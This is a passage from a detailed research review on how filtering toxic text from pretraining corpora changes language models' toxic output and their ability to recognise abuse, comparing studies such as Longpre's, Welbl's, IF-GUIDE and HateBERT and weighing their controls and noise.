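Filtering can also affect abilities unrelated to toxicity. To check this, the team fine-tuned each model to answer questions from one data set, Natural Questions, then tested it on about 30 question sets from different fields, including trivia, school science, news and stories.

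On C4, the average score rose by 0.2% at a threshold of 0.95 and then fell by 0.7%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% as the threshold dropped to 0.3. The strictest filter lowered scores most on questions that draw on web pages (down 4.4%) and Wikipedia (down 3.8%), and barely lowered them on academic questions (down 0.3%). A developer might accept these small losses to halve the toxic output. The team warned that the losses might come from the smaller corpus rather than from the removal of toxic text itself.

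### Less toxic text, or just less text?

This warning also applies to recognition. A filter at 0.3 removes 39% of C4, and a model trained on 61% of any corpus might do worse at many things. The obvious control is a model trained after removing the same amount of text at random. The study has no such model, but it includes others whose training data was cut heavily for other reasons, and these help to separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less text.

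One group of models comes from the Pile. The team sorted its 22 sources into nine domains and trained nine more models, each on the Pile with a different domain removed.

| Domain removed | Text kept | Toxic generation | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73.1% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Code and mathematics | 80.9% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 85.1% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
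| Other academic work | 87.1% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Legal texts | 91.0% | +0.8% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 93.1% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Books | 93.1% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 97.9% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Social (chat logs, subtitles, emails) | 98.8% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

Removing all the code left 80.9% of the Pile and didn't worsen toxicity detection. Filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.5 left 80.7% and worsened detection by 1.6%. The amount of text removed therefore can't explain the loss alone, so the kind of text must matter too.

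The table doesn't prove that recognizing toxicity depends on toxic text in particular. Recognition also fell when the team removed Common Crawl, OpenWeb or Books, by about as much as it did under the filters. Longpre and colleagues point out that web pages and books contain the most toxic text, which would explain these losses. But these sources also contain most of the Pile's ordinary prose about people, including arguments, gossip and jokes. A model might need such writing to tell an insult from a joke, whether or not the writing is abusive. Only a control that removed harmless pages from the same sources could separate the two explanations.

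The evidence on toxic generation is much clearer. Removing Common Crawl cut the Pile by 27% and reduced toxic output by 2.1%, while filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.5 cut it by 19% and reduced toxic output by 26.7%. The amount of text removed can't explain that difference. A developer who wants a less toxic model gains little by removing a whole source. Removing Books hurt the model's ability to recognize toxicity more than filtering at a Perspective threshold of 0.7 did, and the model kept most of its toxicity.

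### Quality filters raised both abilities

The team also used the quality classifier to remove the lowest-rated pages from C4. Recognition of toxic text rose by 1.2% when this filter left 73% of the corpus, but fell by 1.8% when a toxicity filter left 76%. The strictest quality filter removed more than half of C4, so the model must have trained on the remaining text about twice, yet recognition still rose by 1.8%. Training on a smaller corpus or on repeated text therefore doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recognizing toxic text.

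One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, that quality filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity. This looks like a mistake, because the numbers printed with it show the average rising at three of the four quality thresholds and falling by only 0.1% at the mildest one, and the main text agrees with those numbers.

The quality filters also made the models more toxic, by 7% to 11%. Removing the 27% of C4 with the best quality ratings raised toxic generation too, by 9.7%. Documents with high toxicity scores tend to get high quality ratings, so a filter that keeps well-rated pages keeps more of the toxic ones. That could account for the first result but not the second, and the team could not explain why filtering in opposite directions would have the same effect.

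The choice of baseline may explain part of the rise in toxic generation after quality filtering. The paper gives two slightly different sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. In the first set, 3.9% of the continuations of identity prompts were toxic, compared with 3.4% in the second. Measured against the first set, the rise in toxic generation shrinks to between 3% and 6%, whether the filter removed low-quality or high-quality text, and could easily be chance.

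### How much of this could be chance

The two sets of results for unfiltered C4 show how much scores can vary on the same corpus. On Social Bias Frames, the model scored 91.2 in one set and 93.1 in the other. On DynaHate's third round, it scored 89.0 and 87.4. The second set may come from another pretraining run or only from another round of fine-tuning. Either way, a gap of nearly two points on a single test is as large as most of the losses the team attributes to filtering. If the unfiltered model's true score on Social Bias Frames was 93.1, the inverse filter's gain on that test disappears.

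The averages are steadier than the individual tests. Using the second set of results as the baseline changes the strictest filter's loss in recognition from 5.2% to 5.1%, and the inverse filter's gain from 1.4% to 1.5%. Removing Wikipedia, legal texts, academic papers, biomedical papers, code or the social domain from the Pile never changed the average recognition score by more than 0.4%, which gives another rough idea of the noise. A loss of 0.5% could therefore be noise, but a loss of 1.6% is probably real, especially since recognition fell at every step from 0.95 to 0.3 on both corpora.

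Measurements of toxic generation are noisier. Dropping Wikipedia, only 2% of the Pile, seemed to make the model 4.2% more toxic. Noise of that size hardly matters when toxicity falls by 24% or 52%, but it makes the smaller changes hard to interpret. The paper gives margins of error only for the identity prompts, and they don't cover differences between training runs, because repeating each run with a different random start was too expensive.

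### Larger models, and models that work from a prompt

The study tested toxicity filters only at 1.5 billion parameters, a small size even in 2023. Its separate experiments on the age of the training data compared two model sizes. For each year between the date of the pretraining text and the date of the test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 0.41 points on average and a 20-million-parameter model lost 0.08. Larger models may be more sensitive to what is in their corpus, in which case filtering could have stronger effects on them, both good and bad.

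More recent work on general data cleaning also suggests that the effect of filtering depends on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares how well models of several sizes predict text after training on filtered and unfiltered Common Crawl. At the smallest size, 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never seemed likely to catch up with those trained on lightly filtered text. Larger models trained on unfiltered text did overtake their lightly filtered counterparts, and they did so earlier in training as model size increased. The filters removed low-quality pages, not abuse, so the result applies to toxicity filtering only by analogy, but it suggests that developers of very large models have more to lose by discarding text.

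Another limit is that the models were fine-tuned to detect toxic text, with thirty passes through a labelled data set. Many people now give a general model an instruction such as "say whether this comment is hateful", with no special training for the task. Fine-tuning might hide a weakness that would show up immediately in a prompted model, or the weakness might be smaller there because a larger model has read much more text. Longpre and colleagues expected the results to carry over to prompted models but did not test this.

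### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a larger repeat of the whole experiment, with several toxicity thresholds and tests of both generation and recognition. The closest experiment is in *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its developers ran classifiers for hate and for sexual content on each sentence in Common Crawl, removing sentences that scored above the threshold and keeping the rest of the page. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens.

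The researchers tried two extreme thresholds. The loose one, 0.4, removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. The strict one, 0.0004, removed between 29.1% and 34.9% because it caught every sentence with a trace of toxicity. The strict filter generally gave better results on eight standard tests of question answering and common sense, whereas Longpre's team had found that stricter filtering made question answering worse.

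Several differences could account for the disagreement. Dolma's filter removed single sentences and kept the useful part of a page, while Longpre's removed whole documents. Dolma's developers could also discard a third of their web text and still have far more than 150 billion tokens, so their models had no need to train on the same text twice. They also tested their models by prompting, without fine-tuning. The drop in question-answering performance in Longpre's study may therefore be due more to removing whole documents from a limited corpus than to losing toxic text. The eight tests in *Dolma* did not include toxicity recognition, so they can't confirm or refute the more important finding.

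Some newer detoxification experiments have fixed individual weaknesses in the design. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares its method with a toxicity filter that replaces each removed passage with clean text, so the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount of text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) reports three runs for each method, each with a different data order and selection of toxic Reddit posts. That experiment continued the pretraining of an existing model for about four billion tokens, around a fiftieth of what each of Longpre's models was trained on, which is presumably why three runs were practical.

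## Do other experiments confirm that filtering lowers toxic output?

Other teams have found that models write less toxic text when developers remove such text from the training data. These teams used different corpora, filters and model sizes. Where the results allow an estimate, the chance of a toxic continuation usually fell by half or more. But none of the filters stopped models from answering toxic prompts with toxic text.

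### Further training on clean text

Gehman and colleagues tested the effect of cleaner text on a model that had already been pretrained. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and continued its pretraining on the 2% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores in an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus. The model went through these documents, about 150,000 in all, three times. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic documents in the same corpus.

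The researchers trained a third copy of the model on a random sample of documents, each beginning with a marker that labelled it as toxic or non-toxic. They later put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. In the "no prompt" column, the model had nothing to continue.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
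|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After clean text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| After labelled text | 26% | 44% | 84% |

Training on clean text greatly reduced toxic output when the model wrote without a prompt, but the model still produced toxic text for 59% of the toxic prompts. The labels hardly helped. Only about 2% of the documents in that corpus are toxic, so a random sample may have contained too few toxic examples for the model to learn the label.

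Gehman and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples stand out in training and are therefore harder to unlearn. If either is true, a model that had never read that text should produce much less toxic output.

### Training from scratch on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, after removing every document with a Perspective toxicity score above a cutoff of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Their copy of C4 had already been filtered with the original word list, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. The new filters therefore mostly removed text that Perspective rated harmless.

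| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Toxic output fell at almost every step. But the models filtered at 0.2 and 0.1 did about as well on toxic prompts as GPT-2 did after its extra training on clean text. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different models and scored them at different times. Still, it suggests that memorised abuse is not the main reason models continue toxic prompts with more toxic text.

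The unfiltered row also suggests that less toxic training data leads to less toxic output. The share of toxic documents in C4 was about a seventh of that in GPT-2's corpus, and the C4 model wrote toxic text half as often as GPT-2 without a prompt. After toxic prompts, the two models' rates were almost equal (87% and 88%).

The model trained on the 22% of documents that passed the strictest filter predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. This filtering also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. But human raters noticed little difference in grammar or coherence.

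Filtering raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. That is partly the point of filtering, since a model that predicts abuse poorly is less likely to write it. But the loss also rose more on text about actresses than on text about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the English typical of white Americans. The filter therefore also made the model worse at predicting some harmless writing by and about particular groups.

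### A filter built on a model's expectations

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to measure the toxicity of the output. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) avoided this overlap by filtering with a language model.

They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. Then they wrote four "trigger phrases" that sum up the kind of rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They added each phrase after the opening of every document and calculated how likely the model was to produce it there. Such a phrase would be much more likely after a white supremacist essay than after a recipe, even if the essay contained no slurs.

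The score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, so it is negative, and a score closer to zero means a likelier phrase. The team removed a document if any of the four phrases scored above −4.0. If the score is an average over the phrase's tokens, as seems likely, the model gave the tokens of such a phrase a probability of roughly 2% or more on average. This filtering made the corpus 3.7% smaller.

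Eleven of the team's colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But 83% of the marked documents were harmless, and another 6% explained hateful views or argued against them. The phrase "Antifa is anti-American" led the filter to remove a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which asked people to avoid hateful material.

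The team then trained models with 355 million parameters and measured their maximum toxicity with Perspective. It was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 0.88 with a word list alone, and 0.78 with both the word list and the likelihood filter. Perspective would have kept most of the documents that the likelihood filter removed, so the drop can't come only from using the same classifier to filter the text and score the output. Small differences between these scores mean little, though, since a filter that used only the phrase about social justice warriors gave 0.75, lower than all four phrases together.

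Ngo and colleagues also tried reducing a model's toxicity after pretraining. They took the model whose training text had been filtered only with the word list and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the likelihood-filtered text. Its maximum toxicity fell from 0.88 to 0.80, nearly as low as if they had started with the filtered corpus.

### Filtering compared with other treatments

A developer can also filter what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations for each prompt and returned the first one that a separate classifier considered almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none passed. With a model trained on unfiltered data, this reduced failures on toxic prompts from 87% to 31%, without retraining the model. The strictest training filter reduced them to 41%. Using both together reduced failures to 8%, so filtering the training data still helped.

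*IF-GUIDE* compares more treatments, on four models with 160 million to about one billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on four passes over a billion tokens of web text. They tested two filters, one using a word list and the other using the open classifier Detoxify with a threshold of 0.25, and replaced the removed documents with clean ones. They also used Detoxify to score the models' output, which favours the Detoxify filter.

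Here are the results for Pythia-1B, one of the larger models. The last column shows perplexity, a version of cross-entropy loss where lower is better.

| Treatment | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 84.8% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 26.0% | 63.7% | 18.5 |
| Classifier filter | 20.1% | 51.3% | 18.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 17.4% | 69.2% | 19.1 |
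| Reward-guided generation | 2.2% | 25.4% | not reported |
| Suppressing influential tokens | 2.9% | 10.1% | 22.2 |

The classifier filter beat direct preference optimisation on toxic prompts for all four models, but did worse on harmless prompts for three of them. The preference pairs used for direct preference optimisation came from Wikipedia, which may explain its poor results on toxic prompts. Neither filter raised perplexity, perhaps because the researchers replaced the removed text and measured perplexity only on non-toxic documents.

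In reward-guided generation, a second model scores the most likely next tokens, and the language model shifts towards the ones that lead to non-toxic text. This works well but slows down every reply.

The last treatment in the table is the researchers' own. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour, to find the 2% of tokens that did most to make the model write toxic text. During training, they rewarded the model as usual for predicting every other token and penalised it for predicting these.

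That worked much better than either filter, but it made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for a model with Llama 3.2's architecture.

The researchers also tried deleting the most influential documents. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced the smallest model's toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. The classifier filter cut the same model's failures by 46%. Influence scores were therefore a poor guide to which documents to remove, and the method's success seems to depend on keeping the toxic text and training the model against it.

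### Is it the toxicity or the missing text?

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the control missing from Longpre's study, though on a very small scale. Their corpus has about 100 million words, including speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Classifiers marked 3.4% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The team trained one model without those sentences and, as the control, another without the same number of non-toxic sentences.

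Removing toxic sentences reduced bias much more than removing harmless ones did, but both models lost the same small amount of general language ability. The loss in ability therefore came from having less text, and most of the drop in bias came from removing toxicity.

Bias here means how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence, such as one that makes the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man, to its opposite. A polite sentence can be stereotyped, so this doesn't directly test toxic output. The model is also designed to fill in missing words, not to write continuations. The best evidence on toxic output is the replacement design in *IF-GUIDE*, where the filtered Pythia-1B failed on 40% fewer prompts than the unfiltered one, although both trained on the same amount of text.

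### Why a model trained on clean text can still write abuse

Some toxic text gets past any filter, but even a perfect filter wouldn't make abusive output impossible, because language models combine words and ideas in ways that their training data does not. For example, a model trained on pest-control leaflets and news reports about refugees has the words it needs to call refugees vermin.

The prompt also affects how toxic the output is. A base model learns even from inoffensive novels and interviews that a speaker who starts a sentence angrily usually finishes it angrily. If a prompt ends halfway through an insult, the most likely continuation is the rest of the insult. Gehman and colleagues found that prompts with an opening quotation mark, or with a phrase such as "full of", could lead every model they tested to produce toxic text, even when the prompt itself was harmless.

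They also reported that CTRL, steered towards Wikipedia's style with a code at the start of each prompt, was nearly as toxic as the other models after a prompt. They described this version as trained only on Wikipedia, which would make the result strong evidence that clean data isn't enough. But their appendix describes a single CTRL model, trained on books and plenty of ordinary web text as well as Wikipedia.

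Better evidence comes from a study of image generators rather than text models. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model separately on four sets of about eight million images, of which 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6% were unsafe. The unsafe images showed content such as violence, nudity, hate or weapons. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe ones. As the unsafe share of the training data rose, the unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% to 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%.

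Even the model trained on no images labelled unsafe produced unsafe images about one time in six. To check whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% when they trained on filtered real images from the web instead of computer-generated ones.

After ruling out other explanations, the researchers inferred that the model was probably combining safe parts into unsafe pictures, though they didn't show this directly. For example, a model that can draw a knife, a man and a red puddle can draw a stabbing. The separate component that reads the prompt also contributed to the problem. Replacing it with one trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered the share from 16.6% to 9.6%.

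Later training also undid some of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe, and every model became less safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest rise among the models trained on the full-sized collections, though it was still safer than the others. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more skilful and their pictures more realistic, so unsafe pictures were easier to recognise.

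These results may not carry over to text. With harmless prompts, all the image models produced unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time, so filtering made no difference. Filtering made language models much less toxic even with harmless prompts. Further training on safe data also had opposite effects in the two studies. GPT-2 became less toxic after extra training on clean text, perhaps because Gehman and colleagues chose that text for its low toxicity, while Friedrich and colleagues used images selected for their beauty.

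### Which outputs filtering reduces

Counting failures over 25 continuations partly explains why filtering seems to leave a bigger problem after toxic prompts than after harmless ones. The table gives the chance that a single continuation is toxic. As with Longpre's results, this assumes that all continuations of a given kind of prompt are equally likely to be toxic.

| Experiment | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
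|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, extra clean text | 2.6% → 1.0% | 8.1% → 3.5% |
| Welbl and colleagues, threshold 0.05 | 2.3% → 0.7% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| Longpre and colleagues, C4, threshold 0.3 | 2.1% → 0.9% | 7.2% → 3.1% |
| *IF-GUIDE*, classifier filter, Pythia-1B | 1.6% → 0.9% | 7.3% → 2.8% |

These rough estimates suggest that cleaner training data reduces toxic output by a similar proportion, between 45% and 73%, after both toxic and harmless prompts. Models write toxic text much more often after toxic prompts, so a filtered model given a toxic prompt is still about as likely to write something toxic as an unfiltered model given a harmless one.

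Filtering works best against open abuse, such as swearing and slurs, and less well against implied abuse. *IF-GUIDE* reports that filtering reduced Pythia-1B's failures by 40% on the ordinary measure, but by only 27% when a classifier trained to recognise subtle hate scored the same output. Similarly, in the image study, nudity and sexual content rose and fell with their share of the training data, but hateful images showed no clear link to their share, possibly because whether a picture is hateful depends more on context than on any particular object.

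These text experiments show that filtering produces a less toxic base model. None of them put a filtered model through post-training, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts once a developer has turned the model into an assistant.

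## Does reading abusive text make a model better at recognising it?

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models slightly worse at recognising toxic text. Later papers often cite this result, but these citations are not new measurements. Li and colleagues cite it when they argue for keeping toxic data, and *What Are They Filtering Out* (2025), a benchmark of pretraining filters, cites it in its review of earlier work. Most of the other evidence comes from the reverse experiment, in which researchers train an existing model further on abusive text and test whether it recognises abuse better. The further training often helps, but the gains are small, and on ordinary hate-speech tests they mostly disappear once the comparison model gets enough labelled examples.

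### BERT after 1.5 million comments from banned communities

Google's 2018 model BERT learned by filling in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia. It can't hold a conversation, but researchers often fine-tune it into a classifier. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) trained it further with 100 passes over 1.5 million comments (about 43 million tokens) from communities that Reddit had banned for harassment, hate or incitement to violence.

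This changed the model a great deal. For the hidden word after "Women are", the original BERT's top predictions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were three insults about intelligence.

The team then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class of text, out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's labels for a class that are correct with the share of texts in that class that the model finds.

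| Data set | What counts as a hit | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Any swearing or insult | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| HatEval | Hate against migrants or women | 48.0 | 51.6 |

Each score is an average of five runs. The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs, but the other two gains are several times larger. AbusEval uses the same tweets as OffensEval, and the only difference is that it doesn't count swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. HateBERT was therefore hardly better at spotting rude language, but it was better at distinguishing insults from untargeted swearing.

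The advantage didn't always carry over to other data. When the team fine-tuned the models on one data set and tested them on another, HateBERT did better than BERT in four of the six combinations. In the other two, which used HatEval for fine-tuning, it scored about three points lower and caught fewer abusive tweets. Caselli and colleagues say HateBERT leans towards the language of one community, which existed to mock fat people.

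### Abuse, or just the way people talk online?

HateBERT was trained on more abuse than BERT, but also on more casual online conversation. Only about 17% of the Reddit comments contained a word from the team's list of offensive terms. Separating the two effects would require comparing HateBERT with a copy of BERT trained further on ordinary forum posts, and that control is missing.

In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) built something close to this by training BERT further on 1.5 million English texts from forum and comment pages, without selecting for hate. Chat models labelled more than 97% of a large sample of their forum texts, in several languages, as neutral.

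After fine-tuning on English hate-speech data, BERT averaged 86.6 on seven English test sets, HateBERT 86.1 and the forum model 86.9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On AbusEval, where HateBERT had made its largest gain in 2021, it now scored 67.1 against BERT's 67.0, while the forum model scored 70.7. The forum model had almost three times as much new text to learn from, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair to HateBERT. Still, these results don't suggest that training on abusive text helps more than training on ordinary conversation.

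A larger comparison by Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, points the same way. It tested several models on seven data sets, and BERTweet, a model trained on 850 million tweets, scored best on six. On DynaHate, for example, BERT reached 75.6, HateBERT 77.0 and BERTweet 78.3. Most of the test data came from Twitter, which favours BERTweet. As Masud and colleagues point out, tweets also contain plenty of abuse, so BERTweet may have learned to recognise some of it there.

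They also measured how much scores vary by chance. They took five copies of BERT that differed only in the random choices made during pretraining and put a small classifier on top of each. On DynaHate, the scores ranged from 62.5 to 66.0 depending on the random starting points, a wider gap than the one between BERT and HateBERT. These classifiers were simpler than the ones in the main comparison, so the results aren't exactly comparable. But they suggest that chance could explain some of the differences in any experiment that pretrains one model per condition, including Longpre's.

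### Whether labelled examples close the gap

Dang and colleagues found HateBERT far ahead in one situation, when the models were fine-tuned only on Spanish hate speech and then tested on English. BERT scored 36.8, about what a model would get by calling every text harmless, and HateBERT scored 55.4. The advantage vanished once the models had English examples to learn from. The test didn't include the English forum model, so training on ordinary English conversation might have helped as much.

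In another of their tests, adding labelled data helped much more than pretraining on abusive text. Trained on a mixed set of labelled data in three languages, BERT averaged 74.6 on the English tests and HateBERT 75.0. Adding about 46,000 texts labelled by a chat model raised both to about 83.

BERT was pretrained only on Wikipedia and books, which probably contain much less online abuse than filtered web pages do, but fine-tuning was still enough for BERT to match HateBERT.

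Fine-tuning on labelled examples mostly helps a model recognise the kind of abuse the labels cover. Masud and colleagues fine-tuned BERTweet on the OffensEval tweets, where it scored up to 81.7, and then tested it on DynaHate, a set of texts people wrote to fool a classifier, where it scored 49.1 at best. Even after fine-tuning on DynaHate, Longpre's most heavily filtered C4 model was clearly worse at it than the unfiltered one. So fine-tuning seems to close the gap between filtered and unfiltered models for familiar kinds of abuse, but less reliably for texts written to fool a classifier. This matters for moderation because users keep finding new ways to evade detection.

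### Clean text also changes what a model catches

The text a model is trained on can affect how well it recognises abuse, even when none of that text is abusive. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, after removing posts that a classifier marked as hateful. They then fine-tuned each version on the same hate-speech data.

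The overall scores barely changed. On one version of the data, the original RoBERTa reached an F1 of 81.2, and the four partisan models ranged from 80.2 to 81.8. The models differed more in their scores for individual targets.

| Target of the hate | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
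| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning models did better on hate against minorities. Feng and colleagues' claim that the right-leaning ones did better on hate against dominant groups is only partly true, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score of all on hate against men. Many of the gaps are only a point or two, so some may be noise. In one of the paper's examples, both right-leaning models missed a complaint about "race mixing" with Asians that the others caught. In another, only the right-leaning models caught a joke that called priests child abusers.

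The team also combined the partisan models' predictions and got an F1 of 83.6, higher than any single model's score. This suggests that the models had learned to detect different things, and that a corpus with a wide range of viewpoints helps with recognition.

Feng and colleagues didn't test a toxicity filter, but their result matters for filtering because filters remove text unevenly. Among the flagged sentences in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 word list caught those that mention transgender people about 1.6 times as often as those that mention cisgender people. A model that sees less ordinary writing about a group might become worse at recognising hate against that group, even if the filter removed no abuse. That is a guess, and Longpre's average scores can't confirm it because they aren't broken down by target.

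### Asking a model whether a text is toxic

All the results so far depend on fine-tuning. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested how well models recognise abusive text without it. They gave a model a text in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" had a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the model's score for the text was 6/(6+2), or 75%.

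The texts were sentences that GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts. For each of six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on identity, the researchers took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. Accuracy rose with model size.

| Model | Parameters | Toxicity filter on its corpus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | None | No better than chance |
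| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | None | 72.7% |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | Word list | 87.3% |

Google's T5 had the best score, although it was trained on C4, a dataset Raffel's team made for it that excludes every page containing a listed word. This is the main evidence against the idea that removing those pages greatly weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, however. The largest T5 has seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, a different training method and different training text, so an unfiltered T5 might have done better still. The test was also easy, since it used only sentences at the two extremes of Perspective's scale. Perspective might give an implied insult a low score, and the test would then either leave it out or count it as harmless. T5's result shows that a corpus filtered with a word list leaves enough to recognise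 open abuse, but it is only weak evidence about subtle abuse, where filtering would probably hurt most.

Schick and colleagues also varied how they described toxicity. When they asked only whether a text contained "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance, so they hadn't learned what the term meant. The larger ones did reasonably well, but both T5 models improved when the question included a definition. A prompt can therefore supply some of what a model hasn't learned. The wording of the question also mattered, and dropping the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" badly hurt almost every model, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the format.

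### What only abusive text can teach

Extremist groups give ordinary words secret meanings and coin new ones, which are hard to learn without reading the groups' own writing. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one, and tested whether chat models could understand them. Meta's Llama 3.3 translated a phrase that refers to mass murder of women as "extreme emotional distress or rage". It took "roping", which means suicide, to be about romance.

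Llama did better with words made of familiar parts. Of the 1,401 Incels terms that experts confirmed, 570 contained one of seven fragments, such as "maxx" or "cel", and Llama correctly defined "looksmaxx" as improving one's appearance. A model may also be able to learn coded terms from the prompt. Llama correctly defined 44.7% of Incels terms without context and 90.3% when the prompt included ten posts that used the term.

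The team then trained a classifier model further on about nine million posts from each forum. On two tests of radical content, its macro F1 rose by up to 3.6 and 5.2 points. The starting model had already been trained on a lot of social media text, so exposure to ordinary online chatter is a less likely explanation here than it was for HateBERT. But the scores improved even when the forum's ideology was unrelated to the test, so the benefit can't have come only from learning particular code words. De Kock and colleagues mention that toxicity filtering could limit a model's grasp of such language, but they didn't test this.

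Replies in abusive threads may also help a model recognise abuse. If someone posts a slur and the next comment reads "that's racist, delete this", a model that learns to predict the reply has to learn what provoked it, so the reply acts as a label. A filter that removes the whole page loses both comments, and one that removes single sentences, like Dolma's, may keep the objection without the remark it answers. Members of a group also sometimes use a slur for themselves, and a model has to see both friendly and hostile uses to tell them apart. Dan and colleagues warn that filters may remove the friendly uses along with the hostile ones.

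None of these experiments isolated replies or reclaimed slurs, so how much they contribute is unknown.

### What a model can learn from other text

A lot of writing about abuse isn't abusive. An encyclopedia article explains where a slur comes from and whom it insults, a court judgment quotes a threat and says why it was illegal, and a newspaper describes the graffiti on a synagogue. A model could learn from such texts that a phrase is hateful without training on any abusive use of it, but descriptions may not teach the many ways people use the phrase.

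Whether a filter keeps text that discusses abusive language, such as an encyclopedia article about a slur, depends on the filter's design. A word list removes the article because it names the slur, and Schick and colleagues point out that the list used for T5 even contains "sex", "nudity" and "tied up". A classifier may keep the article if its tone is calm, though Ngo's filter also caught some documents of this kind.

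Filters also leave some implied abuse behind. Stranisci and colleagues ran MD-Judge, a moderation model, on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. It marked 2,948 of them as toxic or harmful to some group. Many of these may be false alarms, because two students who read a sample of the sentences that moderation models flagged would have kept 91.3% of them. If even a few hundred were real, a filtered corpus would still contain many examples of politely worded contempt.

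### Recent models and moderation tools

The most useful test for developers today would compare hate speech recognition across recent models whose makers have documented what they filtered. No such comparison seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent tests rank models without considering their training data. For example, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reached 87.9% accuracy on several merged data sets. On a data set of mostly implicit hate, its macro F1 was 48.3, compared with 49.0 for Google's Gemma-7B and 41.2 for a simple method based on word counts.

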